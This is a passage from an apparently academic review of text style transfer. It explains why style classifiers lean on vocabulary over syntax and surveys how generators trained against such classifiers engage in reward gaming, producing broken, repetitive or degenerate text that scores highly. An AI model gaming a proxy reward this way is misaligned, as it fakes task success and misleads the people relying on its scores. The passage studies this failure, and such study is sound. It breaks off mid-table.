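Recurrent networks do not have this limit. They update their state after every word, so the state could record that "not" has occurred and reverse the effect of the next opinion word, even several words later. It could also record that a clause has already appeared twice. But the same network can also act as a bag-of-words model. If each update only adds the new word vector to the old state, the final state is the sum of all the word vectors, which does not depend on their order. A gated network such as the LSTM can come close to this behaviour, and if the resulting loss is low, training puts little pressure on the network to change.

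Transformers like BERT get word order only from their position codes. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) points out that without these codes the model resembles a very large bag of words. With them, the model can represent relations between distant words, but a classifier built on top of it may still ignore that information.

They tested the two questions separately, using three RoBERTa models that other researchers had pretrained on books and Wikipedia: one on normal text, one on sentences with shuffled words, and one without position codes. First they tested whether the encoders' vectors contained information about word order. They froze each encoder, took the vectors of two words from a normal sentence, and trained a logistic classifier to predict which word came first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With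 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normal encoder, 71.8% for the shuffled one, and 50.2% for the one without position codes.

Pretraining on shuffled text worked surprisingly well partly because RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces. The shuffling moved whole words, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, and the encoder could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related.

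Ravishankar and colleagues then compared the encoders with normal and shuffled pretraining after fine-tuning them on particular tasks. On GLUE, leaving out the grammar task CoLA, the encoder with shuffled pretraining scored only 3.3 points lower on average. The gap was larger on two datasets whose developers had filtered out examples that a model could solve with superficial cues. On WinoGrande, where the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the reading-comprehension dataset ReCoRD, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1.

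Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that filtering out easy cues forces models to rely at least partly on word order. That is plausible, although shuffled pretraining may also have deprived the encoder of other knowledge that the harder tasks need. For style classifiers, the first experiment matters as much as the second. Finding word order in BERT's vectors shows only that a formality classifier could use it. Whether it does depends on the fine-tuning examples and on how accurately the classifier can label them using simpler cues.

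### How far single words go

On SST-2, a classifier can label many sentences correctly from their words alone. Pham and colleagues selected 523 sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five random orders they tried. For each sentence, they found the most important word with LIME, which hides words at random and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when a given word is missing. They then looked up that word in a dictionary of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative words.

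The dictionary contained the most important word for 300 of the 523 sentences. All 174 sentences with a positive word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative word were negative. Pham and colleagues combine these rates with the balance of labels and the classifier's accuracy to estimate that a single word can predict the label of at least 60% of sentences in the SST-2 development set.

The 60% is an extrapolation. The dictionary gave the right label for 293 sentences, or 56% of the 523. Pham and colleagues had chosen those 523 because the classifier's labels for them stayed the same when the words were shuffled, so single words probably matter less in the sentences they left out. LIME also needs the trained classifier to find the important word, so a dictionary alone would not reach the same figure. Still, the near-perfect agreement explains why a sentiment classifier can eliminate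 most of its loss without learning how words combine.

### Several cues for the same label

Style datasets give a classifier a similar choice. Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, trained classifiers to tell whether a sentence came from a gothic novel, a philosophy book or a pulp science-fiction magazine. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. They replaced proper names with a placeholder, so that a character's name would not give away the answer, and then removed different kinds of information:

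| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All words except proper names | 86% |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives | 80% |
| Everything else, with placeholders for nouns, verbs and adjectives | 75% |

A classifier given only the content words scores within six points of one given the full text, and one given everything else scores within eleven. The two sources of evidence therefore overlap heavily, and a classifier that has learned one gains little from the other. Gero and colleagues interpret the 75% score without content words as evidence that syntax and function words (such as "the" and "of") can identify a genre. The experiment does not separate the effect of syntax from that of function words, because the classifier still received function words as well as short sequences of words and placeholders. Some of the 75% could come from how often a genre uses "I" or a semicolon.

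A content word is a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to measure. "Spaceship" is good evidence of science fiction, but a philosopher could use the word without changing style. In formality data, it is harder to tell whether a word is a shortcut. "Gotta" is informal, so a classifier that responds to it has learned something about formality. The word becomes a shortcut only if researchers treat the classifier's score as a measure of the whole style, including sentence structure.

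When several features predict the label, the ones a classifier learns first slow its learning of the rest. At the start of training, the classifier gives a formal sentence a 0.5 probability of being formal. The error in the gradient formula is therefore 0.5, and every feature in the sentence gets an update proportional to that error. Suppose the classifier learns the vocabulary quickly, until the words alone contribute a total of 4. The probability is now 0.982 and the error is 0.018, so a word-order feature in the same sentence gets an update about 1/28 as large as at the start.

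Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a mathematical account of it. One experiment in the paper trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and the boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual techniques against overfitting did not restore the curve. The paper also proves that, in a simplified, linear version of a network with two overlapping features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

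The paper also notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the same strong feature dominates in the training and test data. This also means that an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, will not reveal that the classifier ignores those weaker features.

It is unclear how much of this applies to formality classifiers, because the proof covers a simplified network and the experiment used points in a plane. Starvation is probably not complete in GYAFC. The classifiers of Hu, Lee and Aggarwal got between 15% and 18% of shuffled sentences wrong, so a classifier that uses words alone would still have a large error on many sentences. It can learn something about word order from those sentences, which is consistent with the moderate loss of accuracy on shuffled formal sentences.

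### Controlling how much the content gives away

The best direct evidence that a text classifier will rely on an easy cue comes from *Style or Content?*, in which Liu and colleagues treated Bible translations as styles. They cut each translation into five-verse passages and divided these into a shared pool, used in every translation, and exclusive pools, each used in only one. This let them vary the overlap parameter α from 0, where each passage occurs in only one translation, to 1, where every passage occurs in all of them.

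Suppose two translations contribute 100 passages each, and 40 of those passages appear in both. The dataset then has 200 texts. For the 80 texts from shared passages, knowing the passage doesn't help identify the translation, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. For the other 120, the passage identifies the translation, so no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 80/200 × 1 = 0.4 bits. Without the passage, the uncertainty about the style, H(S), is 1 bit, so knowing the passage removes I(C; S) = 0.6 bits. The parameter α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S) is therefore 0.4, which is the fraction of each translation's passages that are shared.

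No passage appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising passages. But Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages in sequence, so at α = 0 one translation probably covered earlier parts of the Bible and the other covered later parts. The classifier could then learn the names and subjects typical of those parts.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of the encoder, at six levels of overlap and averaged the results over three runs. With two translations, where guessing gives 50%, the accuracies were:

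| α in training | Tested at the same α | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifiers with the highest accuracy under matching conditions do worst once content no longer predicts the style. RoBERTa-large reaches 86.7% in the last row, so the texts contain enough other evidence to tell the translations apart, and the model can learn to use it. It hardly learned to do so at α = 0, because content already gave it a low loss. At α = 0.2, content didn't help identify the translation for a fifth of the passages in each one, but the classifier still relied mostly on content.

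The collapse is less complete with more translations. With five, a classifier trained at α = 0 scored 52.1% at α = 1, far below the 79.2% scored by a classifier trained at α = 1. But guessing would score only 20%, so the classifier trained at α = 0 had learned a fair amount about the translations themselves. One likely reason is that some of the added translations are easier to recognise. Accuracy with fully shared content was higher for three translations (89.3%) than for two, even though the classifier had more options to choose from.

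Liu and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers kept information about content. They took the vector that a classifier computes for a passage in one translation and searched for the closest vector in another, after training a simple linear mapping between the two. If the closest vector belonged to the same passage, the classifier had kept information about its content. The search found the same passage more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time at α = 1. All the classifiers started with similarly high rates, since pretrained RoBERTa represents content well. Fine-tuning gradually removed information about content only where it did not help predict the style.

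The study measures reliance on content, and a classifier that relies on content may still be sensitive to syntax. Liu and colleagues did not change the word order, and their translations differ in vocabulary even when they cover exactly the same passages. To limit these differences, they dropped translations that were too easy to recognise, for instance by their unusual spelling or highly archaic language.

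The study supports an argument about syntax by analogy. A strong pretrained encoder failed to learn usable evidence about style when another cue already predicted the label. If vocabulary predicts formality well, the same training method can leave syntax underused, even though the encoder represents it. The analogy is imperfect because content predicted the label perfectly in the α = 0 data, while vocabulary does not in GYAFC. A direct test would need a parameter that controls how much vocabulary the two styles share. At full overlap, both styles would use the same words, as in "Whom did you speak to?" and "To whom did you speak?", and only word order would predict the label.

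### No examples of broken sentences

Even if a style dataset perfectly controlled for vocabulary and content, it would still contain almost no scrambled text and no clause repeated ten times, because people wrote its sentences. GYAFC does contain fragments, but mainly among its informal sentences. A classifier might learn from these that an unfinished sentence is informal, but it gets no examples of broken text made of formal words.

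Suppose a logistic classifier has a feature that counts how often "to" comes directly after "the", as in "story both have of You sides the to consider". If this never happens in the training sentences, the feature's value is always 0. By the gradient formula, the gradient for its weight is then also 0, so the weight keeps its starting value however long training lasts. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* gives the general rule that the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, so training cannot move the weights in a direction that the inputs do not cover. The paper also proves that any weights that give the training inputs the same scores as the best solution are equally good solutions. Two classifiers can therefore have the same minimal loss and give very different scores to a scrambled sentence.

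A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, so training it on normal sentences also changes its scores for ungrammatical ones. However, no term in the loss compares those scores with a correct answer. A two-label classifier also cannot reject a text, because its probabilities for "formal" and "informal" must add up to 1, even for a string of words that is neither.

In practice, a classifier given a damaged sentence often makes a confident prediction from the remaining words. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested RoBERTa on damaged SST-2 sentences. When they deleted the half of the words that contributed least to the classifier's output, 82.5% of the predictions stayed the same. One negative review was reduced to "a–n won do to franchise." and the classifier still labelled it negative with 99.96% confidence. When they instead replaced the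 less important half with copies of one of the most important words, 81.3% of the predictions stayed the same, although crowdworkers judged every such text sampled to be meaningless.

The method accounts for some of that stability because it keeps the words that most influence the classifier. The classifier's confidence is more informative. It averaged 99.1% on the damaged sentences and 99.75% on the originals, so the probabilities barely reflected the damage. This matters for a generator because it can produce such text during training and gets its style feedback from the same kind of probability.

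Gupta and colleagues also found that when training explicitly included damaged inputs, classifiers could learn to recognise them without losing accuracy on normal sentences. The original training had not required classifiers to do this.

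## How a generator exploits errors in its classifier

A classifier's errors matter more in training a generator than in evaluating one, because training changes the generator's outputs in response to the scores. Suppose a formality classifier is right about 99% of ordinary sentences but gives very high scores to one rare kind of broken sentence. On a fixed test set, the error hardly affects the results. During training, the high scores teach the generator to produce more of these broken sentences, which can come to make up most of its output.

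Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) call this reward gaming in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. In the strict sense, reward gaming occurs when a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality, rises while quality itself falls or stays flat. In style transfer, the proxy is the classifier's score.

Tian, Hu and Yu (2018), in *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, give examples from the system that Hu, Yang and colleagues had built a year earlier. When the system had to make a positive review of menudo, a Mexican soup, negative, it turned "the menudo here is perfect." into "the terrible here is awkward." Other outputs went wrong in the same way:

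- "the service was excellent and my hostess was very nice and helpful." became "the awful was nasty and my hostess was very nasty and helpful."
- "if you travel a lot do not stay at this hotel." became "remarkable you travel a lot do brilliant stay at this hotel."
- "avoid if at all possible." became "impressed remarkable at all possible."

The system put opinion words where the sentence needed a noun or a conjunction. In the hotel sentence it replaced "not" with "brilliant", which would raise the positive score from any classifier that counts "not" as evidence of a complaint. Tian and colleagues conclude that the system turned neutral words into sentiment words because this increased its style accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared whole systems and picked the examples by hand, so they did not isolate the classifier's effect.

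The usual measures gave little sign of a problem. A convolutional classifier assigned 86.7% of the system's outputs to the target sentiment, and the system's self-BLEU of 58.4 was the second highest among the nine earlier systems and variants in the comparison.

### Gradients through softened words

In that system, the classifier's error signal reached the generator through blended word vectors. Tian and colleagues use a version of this method called Gumbel-softmax, which gives word *i* the following share of the blend:

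uᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here πᵢ is the decoder's probability for the word, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature that controls how even the blend is. Because of the noise, a less probable word sometimes gets the largest share. Without it, two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would have those same shares at τ = 1, and shares of 0.84 and 0.16 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the more likely word would have more than 0.999. Tian and colleagues started at τ = 1 and halved it after every pass over the training data, to a minimum of 0.001.

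The gradient measures how the loss would change if a word's share at some position grew slightly. Suppose a hypothetical bag-of-words classifier gives "perfect" a weight of +3, "terrible" −3 and the other words in the menudo sentence 0. The original sentence totals +3, so the classifier gives it a 5% probability of being negative. Replacing "perfect" with "terrible" brings the total to −3 and the probability to 95%, for a loss of 0.049. Replacing "menudo" as well gives "the terrible here is terrible", with a total of −6, a probability of 99.8% and a loss of 0.002. The second replacement ruins the sentence but lowers the loss, because the classifier adds −3 for "terrible" in any position.

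The second replacement lowers the loss by less than 0.05, so even a weak penalty for bad syntax could prevent it. The basic objective does not penalize bad syntax in the rewrite, but developers could add a loss term that does. That term would also have to accept blended words and vary smoothly with them, as Tian and colleagues' language-model loss does. An ordinary parser would not work, because it needs whole words and no gradient can pass through its decisions.

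Blending may also introduce new errors. The classifier was trained only on vectors of single words, so a generator could find blends of word vectors that score well although no real sentence would. Lowering τ during training should reduce this risk because it makes each blend almost identical to a single word's vector.

### Rewards for sampled sentences

In reinforcement learning, the generator samples a complete rewrite *y* of the source sentence *x*, and the classifier's score becomes the reward R(y). The common policy-gradient method then moves the generator's weights in the direction

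(R(y) − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several rewrites of the same source. If two rewrites score 0.9 and 0.5, the baseline is 0.7. The update makes every word choice in the first rewrite more probable and every word choice in the second less probable. If the first rewrite has formal vocabulary in a broken order, the update reinforces the order along with the vocabulary, because one number for the whole sentence cannot separate them.

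Reinforcement learning can exploit only the classifier's errors on sampled sentences, whereas a gradient through the classifier can push the generator towards sentences it has never produced. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that, for this reason, image generators trained with direct access to the reward's gradient are more prone to exploiting its errors. But in the paper's own experiments, reinforcement learning also produced unrealistic, high-scoring images under a wide range of rewards, so relying on samples gives limited protection.

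A penalty for bad syntax is easier to add here because a reward only has to be a number, which could come from a parser, a person or a grammaticality classifier. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, scores the style of rewrites with a RoBERTa classifier and scores their fluency separately with a classifier trained on CoLA.

Rewards can also increase the emphasis on vocabulary. The vocabulary reward in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* uses TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in other texts. TF-IDF ignores word order, so scrambling an output would not change this part of the reward, and only the sentence-level classifier could penalise the scrambling.

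### Steering and reranking

A classifier can also influence the output without any change to the generator's weights. In reranking, the generator produces N candidates and the system keeps the one the classifier scores highest. Suppose each candidate has a one in a hundred chance of being a broken text that the classifier scores above every sound one. The probability that the system returns a broken text is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which rises with N from 1% for one candidate to 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

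Generating more candidates helps if the scorer is usually right. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had language models write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the chosen stories better than single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates.

Steering acts earlier, while the generator is still writing. PPLM, a well-known method, uses a classifier's gradient to shift the language model's internal state before it chooses the next word. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) reports that PPLM's developers found it hard to satisfy the classifier without producing degenerate text. They needed a KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original language model. They also mixed the original model's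 word probabilities back in, reranked the outputs and stopped the steering early.

A reranker could include a syntax penalty in its score, or a grammar checker could discard candidates before ranking. Steering needs a penalty that works on unfinished sentences, such as one based on the original model's probability for each next word.

### When a higher score outweighs fluency

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate when a broken text wins. Let p0 be the original language model, p the generator's distribution over texts and β the strength of the penalty. Training maximises

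E_p[R(y)] − β KL(p, p0)

where KL(p, p0) is the average of log p(y) − log p0(y) over the generator's outputs. Putting both terms under one average gives

−β E_p[log p(y) − log(p0(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is highest when the generator's distribution is

p*(y) ∝ p0(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The best generator therefore multiplies each text's original probability under p0 by a factor that grows with the text's reward. If the classifier gives two orderings of the same words equal rewards, the factors cancel, and the orderings' relative probability depends only on p0. A good language model gives "You have to consider both sides of the story" a far higher probability than a scrambled version, so a classifier that ignored word order completely would do no harm in this comparison. A broken text becomes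 more likely relative to the fluent one only if it scores higher, for example because it has an extra opinion word in place of a noun.

Suppose a fluent text is 100 times likelier than a fragment under p0, but the fragment's reward is 0.5 higher. The ratio of fragment to fluent text under p* is

exp(0.5/β) / 100

At β = 0.1, this ratio is 148/100, so the fragment is about 1.5 times as likely as the fluent text. At β = 0.2, it is 12.2/100, so the fluent text is about 8 times as likely as the fragment. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.11. A moderate change in β can therefore change which text is more likely.

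The calculation compares only two texts. If 50 different fragments each had the same advantage in reward, together they would outweigh the single fluent text by about 6 to 1, even at β = 0.2. There may also be many fluent rewrites, so the outcome depends on the total for each group.

How developers turn the classifier's output into a reward also matters. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9997 differ by only 0.05, but their log odds, log(P/(1 − P)), are about 2.9 and 8.1. At β = 1, that difference of 5.2 is enough to outweigh a hundredfold difference in fluency. Log odds therefore reward the generator heavily for making an already confident classifier slightly more confident.

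Using the classifier only to pass or reject texts avoids that incentive. Khalifa and colleagues show that the best distribution then keeps the original relative probabilities of the texts that pass. If a fluent text was 100 times as likely as a fragment and both pass, it remains 100 times as likely. The fragment could still become more likely than the fluent text if the classifier wrongly rejected the fluent one.

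### Training without a fluency term

As β approaches zero, fluency loses its influence, and the best generator produces only the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. In style transfer, collapse onto one text per source can be acceptable, since users may want only one good rewrite. But a style classifier usually scores the rewrite without its source, so the same text could earn the highest reward for every input.

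Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the clearest experiment with a style classifier in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a small transformer to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its log odds as the reward for GPT-2 when it continued passages from novels. Without a KL penalty, GPT-2 learned to continue three unrelated passages with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

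They also tried a bonus for varied output. The text became more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly", but it was still gibberish and the average score was about the same.

With the KL penalty, the continuations were mostly grammatical, but the classifier was still a poor guide to what people wanted. In 77% of contexts, labellers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained with the classifier as its reward. The classifier-trained model continued one passage from a fantasy novel with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." This resembles the customer reviews the classifier was trained on, which may be why it reliably earned a high reward.

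The formula suggests that generators trained from scratch are more likely to exploit classifier errors than pretrained ones. A generator trained only on a style dataset probably separates fluent and broken text less sharply. If it gave the fluent text only 5 times the probability of the fragment, rather than 100 times, the odds at β = 0.2 would be about 2.4 to 1 in favor of the fragment instead of 8 to 1 against it. Such a generator also often has no strong language model to stay close to. The basic style-transfer objective has no KL term, only a reconstruction loss that improves the decoder's English indirectly.

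This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. A fair test would train both kinds of generator against the same classifier with the same objective. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment also limits the claim, since GPT-2 was pretrained and still ended up producing gibberish. Pretraining helps the generator start with fluent text, but only a continuing penalty pushes it to stay fluent as training goes on.

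### Three causes of reward gaming

Pang and colleagues give the fullest demonstration of reward gaming in conditional generation, where a system produces text from a given input. They trace high scores for bad outputs to three possible problems with the reward model's training data. Annotators may have made systematic mistakes, the data may contain an unintended shortcut, or it may leave out some kinds of text, so that the scores for those texts are arbitrary.

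The experiments on each cause used Sudoku, because a program can check exactly whether a grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to fill in the rest. Its reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid.

| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Valid grids from the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
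| Labelling mistakes | 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, labelled valid | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Shortcut | Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% early in training |
| Missing examples | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the experiment with labelling mistakes, the 500 wrong labels made up 0.05% of the million training examples. Yet the classifier accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tried. This error could not lower its test accuracy, because the test data came from the same source and such grids were labelled "valid" there too. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to around 85%, and the average reward passed 0.8. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time.

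The shortcut experiment is the closest parallel to a style classifier that relies on vocabulary. Checking the last nine numbers for repeats is easier than checking every row, column and block, which is what determines whether a grid is valid. The generator learned to avoid those repeats, but 92.8% of its grids without them were still invalid. The classifier gave these invalid grids an average reward of 0.983, compared with 0.999 for valid ones, so the generator could earn little more by solving the puzzle.

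In the experiment with missing examples, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Style datasets have a similar gap, since they contain almost no scrambled or endlessly repeated text.

Pang and colleagues found the same problems in real tasks. For Chinese-to-English translation, they trained a model to predict whether experts would mark each word as an error. Experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data, so adding one rarely risked a penalty. As reinforcement learning went on, ellipses spread to more than three-quarters of the sampled translations. BLEU never exceeded 21.0 during this training, compared with 23.1 before it.

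In another run, the generator favoured the word "conduct". The word made up only 0.01% of the words in the data, but experts had accepted about 95% of its occurrences. The generator then wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In a further run, it began to use "in accordance with" often. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would only lead the generator to use others, perhaps harder to notice.

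A different experiment used BLEURT, a measure of translation quality trained on human ratings, as the reward for translation from German. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but among translations of long passages, repetition rose along with the score. Early in training, translations in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats had an average score of 42.7, while those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. BLEURT did not penalise repetition, probably because only 0.02% of the translations in its training data were that repetitive.

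They also trained a summariser using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. More than 90% of the summaries shrank to two tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, while the shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven. A nearly empty summary can hardly contradict an article, but it isn't useful to readers.

None of these experiments used a style classifier, and Pang and colleagues aimed to show that gaming can happen, not to measure how often. For the Sudoku experiments, they generally chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. This objection is weaker for the translation experiments, where ellipses spread despite a KL penalty of 0.1 and repetition remained a problem under fairly large penalties.

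### Recent cases

Newer systems often replace the classifier with a large language model that scores each output against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to write stories under a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version fluctuated without consistent improvement. The trained model repeated word sequences more often and inserted non-English tokens into some stories.

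The damage was limited, since the trained model still won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained one. Motwani and colleagues found a clearer divergence when they trained models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on the chosen criterion, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. Rewarding style alone could plausibly have the same effect, since style is also a single criterion.

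Repetition also appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model learned to write critiques similar to those of human reviewers. The model wrote far too many critiques when its reward measured how many of the human points it had covered. With a more balanced measure and longer training, it repeated identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

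*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a generator of scientific abstracts that scored 8 out of 8 with one very short sentence. The sentence mentioned the required items, such as the organism, method and research goal. The judge checked each item separately, and no item covered the length or style of an abstract. A classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words has a similar weakness, because a text can satisfy every part of the score without being acceptable as a whole.

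A generator can also learn to exploit its classifier's errors quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker with known errors accepted 69.5% of a model's answers before reinforcement learning and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern held in all five runs, each of which used only 320 sampled answers. But 56.2% of the answers the checker accepted before training were already wrong. A generator that rarely produced broken text would probably take longer to learn that its classifier rewards such text.

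Results with style scorers are more mixed. *AuthorMix* (2026) trained a generator to imitate particular authors, rewarding it for style, preserved meaning or both. The generator almost copied its input when rewarded only for meaning, a simple case of gaming. When rewarded only for style, it had a style score of 0.11, compared with 0.15 when rewarded for both. It had not gamed the style scorer, because its style score stayed low. The comparison covered only two authors and 20 pairs, so the difference may not be reliable.

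No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a style classifier causing a generator to write ungrammatical text. Better pretrained generators may have made the problem rarer, but researchers also seldom test for it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current reward models on 967 pairs of responses, one good and one with a deliberate flaw. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs, but one model did so in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed response left out necessary caveats. The 13 types of flaw include fake authority, missing reasoning and polished but wrong answers, but not broken syntax.

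## What a syntax-aware classifier changed in the generated text

After their shuffle test, Hu, Lee and Aggarwal built SACG (Syntax-Aware Controllable Generation), a style transfer system whose classifier receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence along with its words. If classifiers that neglect syntax lead generators to write broken sentences, a classifier that uses syntax should lead to better ones. SACG appears to be the most direct published test of that idea.

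### From a parse to a style label

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. One word, the root, has no head. Two sentences from earlier, which use the same words to express opposite opinions, would normally get these analyses:

| Word | Head in "The food was good, not bad" | Head in "The food was bad, not good" |
|---|---|---|
| the | food | food |
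| food | good | bad |
| was | good | bad |
| not | bad | good |
| good | none (root) | bad |
| bad | good | none (root) |

"Not" depends on "bad" in the first sentence and on "good" in the second, so the links distinguish two sentences that a bag-of-words classifier has to score identically.

SACG stores the links in an adjacency matrix A, with one row and one column per word. An entry is 1 where there is a link and 0 elsewhere, and every word also has a link to itself. Not counting punctuation, each sentence above has five links between words and six self-links, so 11 of the 36 entries are 1.

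The classifier first turns each word into a vector of 300 numbers. A Bi-LSTM, which is a pair of LSTMs, then reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the two states for each word. Two graph-convolution layers follow, and each layer combines the vectors of linked words:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W⁽ˡ⁾ hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of word *i* at layer *l*. The learned weights W and b are the same for every word, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Since Aᵢⱼ is 0 for unlinked words, each word's new vector depends only on its own old vector and those of its neighbours in the parse. Two layers carry information across two links, for example from "the" through "food" to "good".

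Suppose that one unit in the first layer adds 1 for "not", adds 1 for "bad" and subtracts 1. For simplicity, assume there is no Bi-LSTM and each head receives input from its dependents. The unit then returns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at "bad" in the first sentence. It returns 0 at every word of the second sentence, because "not" and "bad" aren't linked. The paper describes the direction of the links inconsistently, but the unit would work in either direction. If the parser links "not" to "bad", the unit could also recognise "not, in my opinion, all that bad", which is too long for TextCNN's five-word windows.

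An attention step then replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors. The classifier averages the results into one vector for the sentence and computes the style probabilities from it.

*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) explains that dependency trees record which words are related without prescribing their order. If a parser links "to" with "whom" in both "Whom did you speak to?" and "To whom did you speak?", the two questions have the same links. The graph layers alone could not tell them apart, so the classifier would have to rely on the Bi-LSTM. SACG's matrix also leaves out the type of each link, such as subject or object.

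### Training the generator against the frozen classifier

Hu, Lee and Aggarwal use the frozen classifier and two-term objective described earlier, but also parse both the source sentence and the rewrite with Stanza, a parser from Stanford. The generator's encoder, which has the same design as the classifier's lower layers, turns the source sentence's words and the links between them into a vector *z* of 500 numbers. After the decoder writes a rewrite, Stanza parses it to produce a second adjacency matrix, Ã, which the classifier receives along with the rewrite's blended word vectors.

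The classification loss is therefore

L_cla = −log P(y_t | s̃, Ã)

which differs from the basic objective only by including Ã. The new term could make the generator's feedback depend on syntax, but no gradient can pass through a parser's decisions, as noted earlier, and the paper describes no way around this. Stanza presumably parses the most probable word at each position, so Ã stays the same until one of those words switches, and may then jump to a different parse.

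The parse can still affect the gradient by directing it. If δᵢ is the error signal at word *i* after a graph layer, the feedback to word *j* below that layer is

Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ Wᵀ δᵢ

A word thus gets feedback from the words it is linked to, and the classifier can favour a different word given the current structure. But the gradient doesn't show which change of words would produce a better structure. The next parse may raise or lower the loss, but it happens only after the update has changed the words.

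A parser of this kind also cannot reject a sentence, because it finds the best tree for whatever words it receives. One of the systems described earlier turned "the menudo here is perfect." into "the terrible here is awkward." A parser would probably treat "terrible" as the subject, like "menudo" in the original. The two matrices would then be identical, so Ã would not show the error. The classifier's Bi-LSTM might still detect the adjective's odd position, but the training data had few such sentences.

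Programming languages make this easier. *DHRCL* (2026), a method for training models to write code, uses a parser that marks the parts of a program it cannot analyse. The reward is the share of the program's length in units without such errors. If 30 of 40 tokens are in valid units, the reward is 0.75. SACG has no comparable measure of how well formed a sentence is.

### Removing the syntax-aware parts

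Hu, Lee and Aggarwal tested SACG on Yelp and on the family-and-relationships part of GYAFC. They then replaced its encoder with a one-layer gated recurrent network that uses no parse. In a third version they also replaced the classifier with a TextCNN:

| Version | GYAFC accuracy | GYAFC BLEU | GYAFC perplexity | Yelp accuracy | Yelp self-BLEU | Yelp perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SACG | 84.1% | 21.1 | 73 | 93.0% | 57.7 | 74 |
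| Plain encoder | 83.8% | 20.3 | 83 | 92.6% | 56.4 | 85 |
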